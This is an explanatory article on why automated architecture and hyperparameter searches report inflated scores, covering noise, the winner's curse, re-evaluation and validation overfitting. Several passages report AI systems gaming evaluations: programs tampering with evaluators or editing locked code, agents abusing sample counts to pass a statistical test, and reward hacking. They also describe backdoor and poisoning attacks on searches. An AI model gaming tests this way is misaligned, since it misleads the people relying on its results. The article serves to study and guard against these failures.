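# Fitness gaming and shortcut exploitation in automated neural architecture search

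## What is automated architecture search, and when is a high score false?

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. Training fits a network's weights to data, but someone must first choose the architecture, which is the number of layers, what each one computes and how they connect. In architecture search, a program makes this choice by trying many designs, scoring them and returning the one with the best score. Hyperparameter optimisation does the same for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a step training takes at each update. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of the field, *Neural Architecture Search*, that some researchers treat architecture search as a branch of hyperparameter optimisation.

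The idea of automated architecture search dates from the late 1980s. According to a 2018 survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, *Neural Architecture Search*, it became a mainstream research topic in 2017, after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le got competitive results on two standard benchmarks with a search that ran on 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. By 2023, according to White and colleagues, searches had found architectures that outperformed the best human designs on many tasks.

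An architecture search keeps the networks that score best. A network can score well because it is good, because of luck, or because the scoring procedure happens to favour it.

### The search loop

Elsken and colleagues divide a search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs that the program may choose from, which can range from a few thousand to more than 10^20. The search strategy picks a design from that space. The evaluator (the code, data and training budget used to test a design) then returns a score, which the strategy uses to choose the next design. This loop repeats until the search budget runs out.

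A candidate is one proposed design, hyperparameter setting, or training script, depending on what the search varies. Its fitness is the number the evaluator returns. The term comes from evolutionary search but applies equally well to other kinds of search.

White and colleagues write the task as two nested problems. For an architecture a, training finds the weights w*(a) with the lowest loss, a measure of error, on the training data. The search looks for the architecture whose trained weights have the lowest loss on the validation set, a separate body of data that guides the search:

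min over a of L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) = argmin over w of L_train(w, a)

The designers' true objective is good performance on new data, after full training, under the rules they had in mind. Neither half of this formula includes that objective. The designers set aside a test set to estimate it, and the search should never use that set.

Practical evaluators measure the true objective even less directly. Early searches could take thousands of GPU days because they trained every candidate from scratch, so later ones often score candidates at a lower fidelity, with shorter training, a smaller copy of the network or less data. Others skip the candidate's own training and may instead use a surrogate, a model that predicts the score from a description of the candidate, or a zero-cost proxy, a formula that scores the untrained network from one or a few batches of data.

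### How the strategies differ

Random search trains randomly drawn candidates and returns the one with the best validation accuracy. With k draws, it will in expectation reach the top 100/k per cent of the space, which is enough if the space contains many good designs. Something similar seems to hold when language models write the candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

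Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained candidates. At each step it picks parents, usually favouring high fitness, makes altered copies (with an extra layer or a different operation, for example), trains the copies and drops the weakest or oldest members. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but encodes each candidate as a point in a space of numbers. Every point moves partly towards the best position it has visited and partly towards the best position the swarm has found.

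In reinforcement learning, a controller network generates an architecture piece by piece, and the architecture's validation accuracy is the reward used to update the controller. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the candidates scored so far. An acquisition function then picks the next candidate to train, balancing a high predicted score against the value of exploring regions where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain.

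Gradient-based search works on all the candidates at once. Each layer computes a weighted mixture of the available operations, y = Σ αᵢoᵢ(x), where the αᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. The search alternates between adjusting the network's weights on training data and adjusting the αᵢ on validation data. At the end, it keeps only the operation with the largest αᵢ in each layer. The network made of these mixtures is one form of supernet, a large network whose weights all candidates share.

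Searches run by language-model agents are the newest kind. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, describe AgentNAS, in which a planner model proposes up to eight architectures at a time, each with its own training recipe, and a second model writes the code. The system trains each candidate for 30 per cent of the proposed schedule. The planner then reads the leaderboard, summarises what worked and proposes again, for at most 160 evaluations. The system fully trains the eight candidates that did best on validation data and uses the best of those as the starting point for a conventional search, by default an evolutionary one.

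An AgentNAS candidate includes its training recipe. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes another language-model search, which instead holds training and evaluation fixed, so any improvement must come from the architecture. A candidate that controls more of the process has more ways to reach a false high score.

An architecture search uses scores not only to pick the final winner but also to select parents, move the swarm, or train the controller along the way. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in an evolutionary search, one candidate with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its trick through the population.

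### Why the maximum favours error

Write the fitness of a candidate a as

f(a) = t(a) + b(a) + ε(a)

Here t is the true objective. The systematic error b recurs whenever the same evaluator scores the same candidate. The noise ε comes from the random initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the random choice of validation examples. It changes when the candidate is scored again with new random seeds and new data. If a low-compute evaluation lowers every score by the same amount, b excludes that shared drop because it doesn't affect the ranking. A false score is a fitness value that overstates t.

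Take four invented candidates, with accuracy in per cent:

| Candidate | True objective t | Systematic error b | Noise ε | Fitness f | Fitness without noise (t + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| B | 93.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| C | 92.9 | +0.7 | +0.3 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| D | 92.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 92.6 | 92.3 |

The search returns C, which has only the third-highest true accuracy of the four, and reports an accuracy one point too high. This happens even though the evaluator is unbiased overall, since each column of errors sums to zero and average fitness equals average true accuracy. If the designers notice the noise and score every candidate many times, B wins, which is an improvement. A still loses because the evaluator always scores it 0.6 points too low, and repetition doesn't correct that error.

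The pattern is general. Let w be the candidate with the highest fitness, o the truly best one, and e = b + ε the total error. Since w won, f(w) ≥ f(o), and therefore

e(w) − e(o) ≥ t(o) − t(w) ≥ 0

Whatever the errors look like, the error of the winner, w, is at least as large as that of o, the candidate that should have won, because f(w) is never below f(o) and t(w) is never above t(o). If each candidate's error also averages zero, then f(o) averages t(o), so the winner's fitness overstates its true objective on average whenever the errors are large enough to change which candidate wins.

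*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) points out that in decision analysis, the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. This effect is more commonly called the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) applies the idea to, among other things, picking the machine-learning model that performs best on the data at hand. If three equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score is 0.85 points too high on average. With sixteen candidates, it is 1.77 points too high.

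How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the measure as the goal plus an error, which they mostly assume is independent of the goal. When goal and error are both normally distributed, selecting more strictly on the measure keeps helping even when selection is already very strict. When the errors have thick tails, so that huge ones are rare but not negligible, stricter selection can stop helping early or even make things worse. If measure and goal correlate at 0.99 across all candidates, their rule of thumb for thick tails is to select no more narrowly than the top 14 per cent, while their approximation for the normal case would allow selection down to roughly one candidate in fifty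 billion. An evaluator with a bug is more like the thick-tailed case, because nearly every candidate gets a sensible score and the one that hits the bug is selected for its absurdly high score.

### Four sources of false scores

The ε in the formula is luck, and its size depends heavily on how much data is used for each comparison. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when these decisions were based on 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when they were based on 256. The loops changed prompts, not architectures, so the figures do not carry over to architecture search, though the keep-if-better step is the same. Re-evaluation, which scores the selected candidate again with fresh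 seeds or fresh data, exposes this kind of error.

Short runs, shared weights, surrogates and proxies are all biased stand-ins for full training. They consistently favour some designs for reasons unrelated to final quality. Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this from misleading the search, because the search ends up in an unusual part of the design space. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a predictive model is accurate and calibrated, and passes a check on separate data. The model predicts a large benefit from the option it ranks highest, but the real benefit is zero. The case is stylised, but the same mechanism, the exploitation of errors where data are sparse, also occurs with simple estimators.

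A candidate can also improve its score on some metrics without getting any better. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model search for cosmological algorithms, including one to sharpen the faint pattern that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of matter. The fitness was a correlation averaged evenly over all length scales, but the signal sits mainly at large scales, so the search produced algorithms with high fitness that were useless for science. A revised metric largely fixed the problem. False scores can also come from a missing check. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), candidates had to choose which entries of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator never checked that the list they returned fitted the budget, and evolved programs received false scores as a result.

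Tampering means raising fitness by reading, altering or bypassing the evaluator. Examples are a training script that copies the answers from the validation file and one that overwrites its own result. Copying the answers is also a form of leakage, in which information about the answers reaches the model under evaluation. Leakage can also happen by accident, for example when the same image is in both the training and validation data.

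A high score can be false because of luck, a biased proxy or a metric that can be changed, and none of these requires intent. The search produces variants whose scores contain different errors, then keeps the variant with the highest score. A shortcut is a feature of a candidate that raises fitness without raising the true objective. Fitness gaming is a search's systematic selection of shortcuts, whether or not anything in the search represents the evaluator. A lucky seed is not a shortcut, because the luck does not repeat. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and lists "(unintentional) reward hacking" among the difficulties encountered.

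Asking about intent makes sense for tampering, since a language-model agent may be able to read the evaluator's code, but tampering alone is little evidence of intent. In the memory-budget project, a later program gained its score by changing code that was supposed to be locked. The search software, OpenEvolve, did not enforce the lock, and its default prompt did not mention the markers that show which code is open to change.

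These four sources overlap with an older classification. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates "regressional" effects, where selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its noise, from "extremal" effects, where selection reaches cases in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. Luck produces regressional effects, and biased stand-ins mostly produce extremal ones. The paper's "causal" effects include setting the metric directly, and its "adversarial" effects require another agent with its own goals. An ordinary evolutionary search contains no such agent, so it can game a metric without being adversarial in this sense.

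### Two neighbouring subjects

Researchers also speak of shortcuts that a trained network learns from its data. A classifier meant to tell cows from camels may learn to look at the grass and sand behind them. Training puts that shortcut into the weights whether or not anyone runs a search, while fitness gaming happens in the choice between networks. Both can happen together. If the validation pictures have the same backgrounds as the training pictures, a search will tend to favour architectures that pick up backgrounds easily.

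Attacks by outsiders are a different case because the attacker wants the bad result. *The Dark Side of AutoML* presents an attack called EVAS, which uses architecture search to find networks with a built-in backdoor, a weakness that specially made inputs can trigger. Because the backdoor is in the architecture, it remains even after the network is retrained from scratch. The search does what its operator intends, and the harm falls on whoever adopts the network later.

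An attacker can also corrupt the data used in someone else's search. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, tested four such poisoning attacks on four search algorithms, using two standard image benchmarks. Accuracy fell only slightly, but these algorithms are expected to improve it by only a few percentage points, and the poisoning could erase a substantial part of that gain. Training-free search methods were the least affected, though the architectures they found performed about as well as random picks from the search space.

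## How much of the winner's score is luck?

Two numbers largely determine how far luck inflates a winning score: the size of the noise in one evaluation and the number of candidates.

### Noise in a single evaluation

An architecture trained twice usually gets two different scores, because its initial weights and the order of its training examples are random. The random seed, a number that starts the program's random number generator, determines the weights and the order. Hardware also adds some noise, because a graphics processor splits a sum among parallel threads that finish in a varying order, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. These small differences can grow over thousands of training updates.

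Hardware noise seems to be a smaller problem than the choice of seed. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect had 18 language models try to speed up the training of a small GPT. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agents found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changed the result, but by much less than changing the seed did. A blogger trained seven extra language models for *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) because some of the improvements he had measured, one of them only 0.3 per cent, might have been noise. The initial weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness later in training had little effect. Seven models are too few to show whether this holds in general.

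The validation set adds noise because it is a finite sample. If a network classifies 94 per cent of all possible images correctly, its accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen images has a standard deviation of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or 0.24 percentage points. Candidates scored on the same images share part of this error, and the shared part cancels when they are compared. Hu and Tang give the variance of the measured difference between two candidates as (q − d²)/n, where n is the number of validation examples, q is the share of examples that exactly one candidate gets right, and d is the true difference in accuracy. For two equally accurate networks with q = 4 per cent and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points. Retraining with new seeds does not remove this noise. Removing it takes fresh data, which matters more when a search uses one validation set thousands of times.

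### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose that K candidates have exactly the same true accuracy t, and that each score adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest noise. The chance that a single score lies less than x standard deviations above t is Φ(x), the normal distribution function, so the chance that all K scores do is Φ(x)^K. For K = 100 this reaches one half at x = 2.46, which means that the best of 100 scores is as likely as not to lie more than 2.46 standard deviations too high. The average is slightly higher, at 2.51. Writing κ for this average, the expected overstatement is

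E[best score] − t = σκ

With σ = 0.3 percentage points, an assumed but plausible value for a small image benchmark, this gives:

| Candidates K | κ | Expected overstatement in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.22 points, whereas doubling the noise doubles the overstatement. A search that halves the length of its training runs to test twice as many candidates may therefore lose more from noise than it gains from the extra candidates, if the shorter runs are noisier.

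Runs of one architecture that differ only in their random seed are equally good candidates by construction, so an experiment with seeds comes close to this model. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard scanned up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The variance was not very large, but he reported that it was surprisingly easy to find a seed that performed much better or much worse than average.

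### When the candidates really differ

Real candidates are not all equally good, which makes the winner's curse milder, since a high score is now partly a sign of quality. Suppose that true accuracy varies between candidates with mean μ and standard deviation s, again normally. The best estimate of a candidate's true accuracy t, given its score f, is then

E[t | f] = μ + h²(f − μ), where h² = s² / (s² + σ²)

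The factor h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the average. The winner's expected overstatement becomes (1 − h²)κ√(s² + σ²), the form Hu and Tang use for candidates with independent noise.

Suppose 100 candidates have an average true accuracy of 93.0 per cent, with a true spread of s = 0.4 points and noise of σ = 0.3 points. Then h² = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The best score will average 94.25, and shrinkage reduces this to 93.0 + 0.64 × 1.25 = 93.80, so the winner's score is about 0.45 points too high. The truly best candidate averages 94.0, so noise also lowers the real accuracy of the search result by 0.2 points, because the candidate with the highest score is not always the best one.

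The true spread makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows for other values of s:

| True spread s | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 2.62 | 2.40 | 0.22 |

Early in a search, when the candidates vary widely, the leader is probably a good design. Later, the population in an evolutionary search often consists of close relatives with nearly the same true accuracy, and luck may account for nine tenths of the winner's lead. The two situations look much alike on a leaderboard, since the winner in the second row of the table still leads the average by 0.79 points.

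To use the formula, designers need s and σ. They can get σ by training a few candidates several times, and s² by subtracting σ² from the variance of all the scores. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise σ is 0.3, the true spread s is 0.4.

Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on their prompt-rewriting loops. With 16 test items per decision, the best rewrite's real lead over its generation was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking them by an amount estimated from the loop's own records brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth. But estimates from single runs were imprecise, and the normal model gave estimates that were too high when a few rewrites were extremely bad, because these outliers inflate s without making the good candidates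 easier to tell apart.

### A change of random seed as an "improvement"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released autoresearch in March 2026. A coding agent edits one training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the edit only if it lowers validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text. According to Fortune (2026), some critics said Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning, which includes architecture search.

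One of the kept edits changed the random seed from 42 to 137. *vibe research* (2026) singles it out as a sign that the system is closer to automated hyperparameter search than to autonomous science. A new seed does not improve the recipe, but a keep-if-better rule accepts it whenever the score rises. If the current best version had average luck, a change with no effect would pass half the time, and a change that made things worse by one standard deviation of the noise would still pass about 16 per cent of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that when such a harmful change is accepted, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high, so the loop records a gain of about half a standard deviation.

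Rerunning the script would not have exposed the lucky seed, because the seed is now fixed at 137 in the script and the score would be nearly the same. A useful check has to use different seeds. A lucky initialisation can be a small real gain for someone who only wants to use that one trained network, but it is worthless to someone who wants a recipe that works in other runs and at other sizes.

Karpathy reportedly noted that seed 137 had not helped in a later session, and that another edit that the search had kept, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 5 per cent of training, had not reproduced either. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha quotes Karpathy's comment that "These things are fragile" and also writes that some gains did not carry over from one session to the next.

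The website Garry's List counts 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements in Karpathy's progress plot, and adds, "Every green dot helped. Every gray dot was correctly discarded." Single five-minute runs can't support this claim. But some of the kept edits were probably real improvements, though the plot doesn't show which. If all 83 versions had been equally good, the k-th would have had a one-in-k chance of beating everything before it, whatever the distribution of the noise. The expected number of record scores, counting the first run, would then be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/83, or about five, which is well below 15.

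Results on larger models support the same conclusion. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that changes found on 12-layer models also improved 24-layer models, and cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Testing an improvement on a different model size is a harder test than repeating the run with a new seed.

### Six finalists on fresh seeds

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared scores from a search with later scores on fresh seeds. The search was over reward functions, not architectures. Each candidate was a set of twelve numbers that set the reward an agent in a small grid world received for events such as picking up an object or opening a door. Fitness was the agent's success rate averaged over its whole training, on two tasks with three seeds each, so each candidate required six training runs.

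Two searches tried 120 candidates each. One drew them at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each generation, moves and reshapes it towards the best-scoring ones. Metoyer then rescored the top three from each search with ten fresh seeds per task.

| Search | Candidate | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
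|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

In the search, every CMA-ES finalist ranked above every random-search finalist. On fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists fell and all three random-search finalists rose, which put every random-search finalist above every CMA-ES finalist.

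The winner's curse could explain the falls. CMA-ES concentrates its later candidates around earlier winners, so it may well have been choosing among near-equals, where luck matters most. But as Metoyer points out, the winner's curse doesn't predict that the other three would rise. He offers the different sets of seeds as a competing explanation and differences between processors as a further source of noise, but he tested neither. The table also contains fewer independent observations than it appears to. Candidates in a CMA-ES generation shared seeds and, judging by their numbers, candidates 92 and 94 were in the same generation, so a lucky set of seeds could have lifted both scores.

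In a third measurement, Metoyer took the best re-scored finalist from each search, candidates 113 and 57, and trained both again with 20 new seeds per task. Averaged over the two tasks, candidate 113 scored 0.59, the same as on its first fresh seeds. Candidate 57 dropped from 0.63 to 0.58, below its original search score, so its earlier rise was at least partly luck. Choosing the best re-scored finalist had brought back a little of the winner's curse. On a task that neither search had used, candidate 113 did clearly better than candidate 57. The experiment is good evidence that three seeds were too few to rank the finalists, but weak evidence that CMA-ES is more prone to lucky winners than random search.

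### What re-evaluation costs

Re-evaluation works because fresh noise is independent of the noise that made a candidate win. A single candidate's average over m new runs has no selection bias from its old seeds, and the random part of its error shrinks to σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the score from one run. Removing the luck of the validation sample as well requires evaluating the new runs on new data.

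Re-scoring adds little compute if only the finalists get extra runs. A search that trains 1,000 candidates once each can train its top ten another ten times with 100 extra runs, or 10 per cent more. Training every candidate ten times would take 9,000 extra runs. Metoyer used 120 of 1,560 training runs for re-scoring, about 8 per cent. If designers also use the re-scored averages to pick the winner, a smaller winner's curse returns. With ten equally good finalists, ten runs each and σ = 0.3, the best average is still about 0.15 points too high. Designers who want an unbiased final score have to measure the chosen candidate again.

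Detecting a small difference between two finalists takes many runs. If each finalist is run m times and the standard deviation between runs is σ, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/m). With σ = 0.3 points, each finalist needs 18 runs for a true gap of 0.2 points to equal two standard errors, and 72 runs for a gap of 0.1 points.

Prime Intellect's agents tried to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. They could test ideas on single runs, but to claim a record they had to train the recipe eight times, on seeds they couldn't change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859. With that margin, a single recipe has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on luck alone, but a hundred independent claims with no real merit would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of producing a false record. Under this stricter test, a baseline that the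 public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps needed 3,290 to pass. The company introduced such rules after agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

The stronger agents ran borderline ideas on three seeds instead of one, and used all eight only when their own estimate of the noise justified it. Comparing two recipes on the same seed also helped, since it cancels some of the noise they share. This should work less well for architectures, because changing layer sizes also changes the initial weights that a given seed produces.

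Requiring a second test before accepting a change does not always improve the search. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent called Arbor that replaces its current best version only when the new one also improves on held-out data. Hu and Tang tried a related rule that selects a rewrite on half of the test items and confirms it on the other half. With 16 items, loops using this rule ended 1.6 points below loops that accepted any apparent improvement, a difference within the noise. A strict significance test did worse and missed most of the available gain on one task. When the test set is small, a strict rule rejects real improvements as well as those due to luck.

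Checking the final result was more useful. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth of the resources used by the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, so a trustworthy figure for one run would take a few hundred items.

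### Ageing evolution

Re-evaluating candidates at the end can't correct the search itself, which may have already spent much of its budget on relatives of a lucky candidate. In an evolutionary search that removes the worst member of the population at each step, a candidate with a lucky score can survive for a very long time because the search never measures it again, and it keeps being chosen as a parent. Particle swarms have a similar weakness because they use stored best scores to guide the search.

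In 2019, Esteban Real and colleagues proposed a remedy in a search for image classifiers. Their method, ageing evolution, removes the oldest member of the population at each step, regardless of its score. It chooses each parent by drawing a random sample from the population and taking the member with the best score. Because every candidate disappears after a fixed number of steps, a design can persist only through descendants, each of which gets its own score with fresh noise.

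In a population of 100 with samples of 25, the candidate with the highest score becomes the parent whenever it is in the sample, which happens at a quarter of the steps. It survives for 100 steps, so it leaves about 25 children. If its score was lucky and its true quality is only average, the children will tend to score no better than average, and its line will soon die out. If it is good, many of its children will score well too. The children therefore serve as a rough re-evaluation of their parent without extra training runs, although each differs slightly from it.

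Ageing gives only limited protection. The search can still waste 25 evaluations on one lucky score, and it can lose a truly good design if all its altered copies happen to be worse. Ageing also does not correct the final score, because the algorithm returns the best-scoring candidate from its whole history, including candidates it has removed. That candidate's score is still subject to the full winner's curse, so the candidate needs re-evaluation like any other.

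Hu and Tang tested another method of keeping lucky scores from persisting, in which they drew new test items for every generation. It did not improve the final result in the one setting they tried, with three seeds. Neither method corrects systematic error. If the evaluator consistently overrates a feature, children still inherit it.

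## Do searches overfit the validation set they reuse?

In most searches, one candidate's luck depends on that of earlier candidates, because all candidates are scored on the same validation examples and earlier scores determine what the search tries next. The calculations so far mostly leave out this dependence. Each score contains a little information about the particular validation examples, and a search can overfit to them by accumulating that information, which is called adaptive overfitting.

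An artificial example shows how large this overfitting can be. Suppose the validation set holds 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can predict, so every model's true accuracy is 50 per cent. A search submits 1,000 lists of random answers, and the best list scores about 51.6 per cent by luck. The search then reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50 per cent, which raises the average score to about 50.4 per cent. Finally, it combines all 1,000 lists by majority vote on each question. The combined list scores about 60 per cent, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions. This one extra submission, built from the earlier scores, raises the overstatement of accuracy from 1.6 points to 10.

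Ordinary searches don't combine candidates like this on purpose, but an evolutionary search could gradually overfit the validation set in a similar way by crossing two parents that each happen to suit some of its examples.

### Bounds for 1,000 candidates

If someone picks a candidate before looking at the validation set, Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that its validation accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of validation examples. With k such candidates, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

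ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, ε is √(10.6/20,000), or 0.023. With 95 per cent confidence, all 1,000 scores, including the winner's, lie within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. Because k appears inside a logarithm, increasing it to 10,000 would raise the bound only to 2.5 points.

The argument fails when candidates depend on earlier scores, because the validation data then influence which candidates the search proposes. The bound still holds if k counts every candidate the search could have proposed under any sequence of scores. Accuracy on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so 10,001^999 sequences could precede the 1,000th candidate. That makes k about 10^3996 and the bound 68 points, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The bound now grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates evaluated. Splitting the validation set into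 1,000 groups of ten examples and using each group once gives a similarly loose bound of 73 points.

Real searches can produce far fewer winners than this count allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a theorem that counts descriptions instead of score sequences. Suppose that b bits are enough to describe the winner, in a code fixed before the search, and that training turns the description into a network without using the validation data. Then at most 2^b winners are possible, and

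ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/0.05)) / 2n)

The bound does not depend on the number of candidates tried. A recipe with ten choices and eight options for each takes 30 bits to specify, which gives a bound of 3.5 points whether the search tries a thousand recipes or a million. The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000.

| What the winner can be | Possible winners | Bound in points |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 candidates fixed in advance | 1,000 | 2.3 |
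| Anything, depending on 999 earlier scores | about 10^3996 | 68 |
| A recipe of 30 bits | about 10^9 | 3.5 |
| An architecture from a space of 10^20 | 10^20 | 5.0 |
| The result of a prompt of up to 32 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | about 10^160 | 14 |

A conventional architecture search therefore has some protection, because it can only return a network in its search space, and the majority vote of 1,000 random lists is not in that space. An agent that writes whole training scripts has much less of this protection. But all these figures are upper bounds, and even the smallest is several times larger than the few tenths of a point that often separate finalists, so only experiments can show how much overfitting actually happens.

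### Tuning that makes the result worse

According to Bertran and colleagues, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot warned in 2010 that optimising a noisy selection criterion, such as a cross-validation score, can cause overfitting as large as the differences between learning algorithms. In their experiments on synthetic data, validation performance kept improving while test performance got worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer point out in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) that Cawley and Talbot's evidence from real data was more limited.

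Schneider and colleagues define this failure precisely. The current leader of a search is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point. Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 14 per cent, a later leader has 10 per cent, and the final leader has 11 per cent despite its better validation score. Overtuning is then one percentage point. The search gained four points and then lost one, so relative overtuning, the share of the gain that was lost, is 0.25. A value of 1 means the final leader's true error is the same as the first configuration's.

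This differs from the gap between a winner's validation score and its test score. A search can still pick the right configuration if all its scores are five points too high.

Schneider and colleagues computed relative overtuning for seven published collections of tuning runs. They left out runs that never improved test performance by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 60 per cent of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their gain. But in about 10 per cent, the final configuration was worse than the one the search had started with. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15 per cent ended with a configuration worse than their first.

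These figures come from random searches and fixed grids, in which no candidate depended on an earlier score. They are evidence that the winner's curse does harm, but not that feedback makes it worse. Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by comparing random search with two Bayesian optimisers, which do use earlier scores. Overtuning was slightly more frequent with the optimisers, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred. One of the two also found configurations that did better on test data. In another study they cite, on 64 datasets, Bayesian optimisation widened the gap between validation and test scores, and the gap grew with the number of trials. Its final test performance was still slightly better than that of random search.

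Small datasets are the main risk factor for overtuning. A closer analysis covered 14,400 random-search runs on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Going from 500 examples to 5,000 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. With 500 examples and a fifth held out for validation, each score is based on 100 examples, so an accuracy of 85 per cent has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off about three quarters of the way through the 500 trials. Flexible models such as boosted trees and neural networks were more prone to overtuning than a simple linear model.

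Language-model agents that write training scripts appeared to overfit more. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran such agents on 22 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The agents guided their search by five-fold cross-validation, in which a script trains on four fifths of the data and predicts the remaining fifth, then repeats this for each fifth and averages the results. The best agent in the main comparison earned a medal in 47.7 per cent of its attempts. If each agent had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score, medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search algorithm.

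The comparison can't establish the systematic overfitting that Toledo and colleagues infer from it. Choosing by test score gives the best possible result on that test set, luck included, so any noise in the validation scores creates a gap even if the search hasn't overfitted the validation set. By the definitions of Schneider and colleagues, the 9 to 13 points measure "test regret", not overtuning, because they compare the chosen candidate with every candidate tried.

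### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Reusing test sets appears to have caused less overfitting on standard machine learning benchmarks than theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new images, but models that had done better on the old test sets largely did better on the new ones too, which suggests that overfitting was not the main reason for the drop. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied over a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants could see their scores on a public leaderboard during the competition but a separate test set decided the final ranking. They compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

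These results have several possible explanations. Models that people build in practice make very similar predictions, so a thousand of them have far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand sets of random guesses. Tasks with many classes are also harder to overfit, because a score gives less information about the correct label for any one example. Neither study covered automated searches, though, and a program can submit more candidates overnight than a Kaggle team submits in months.

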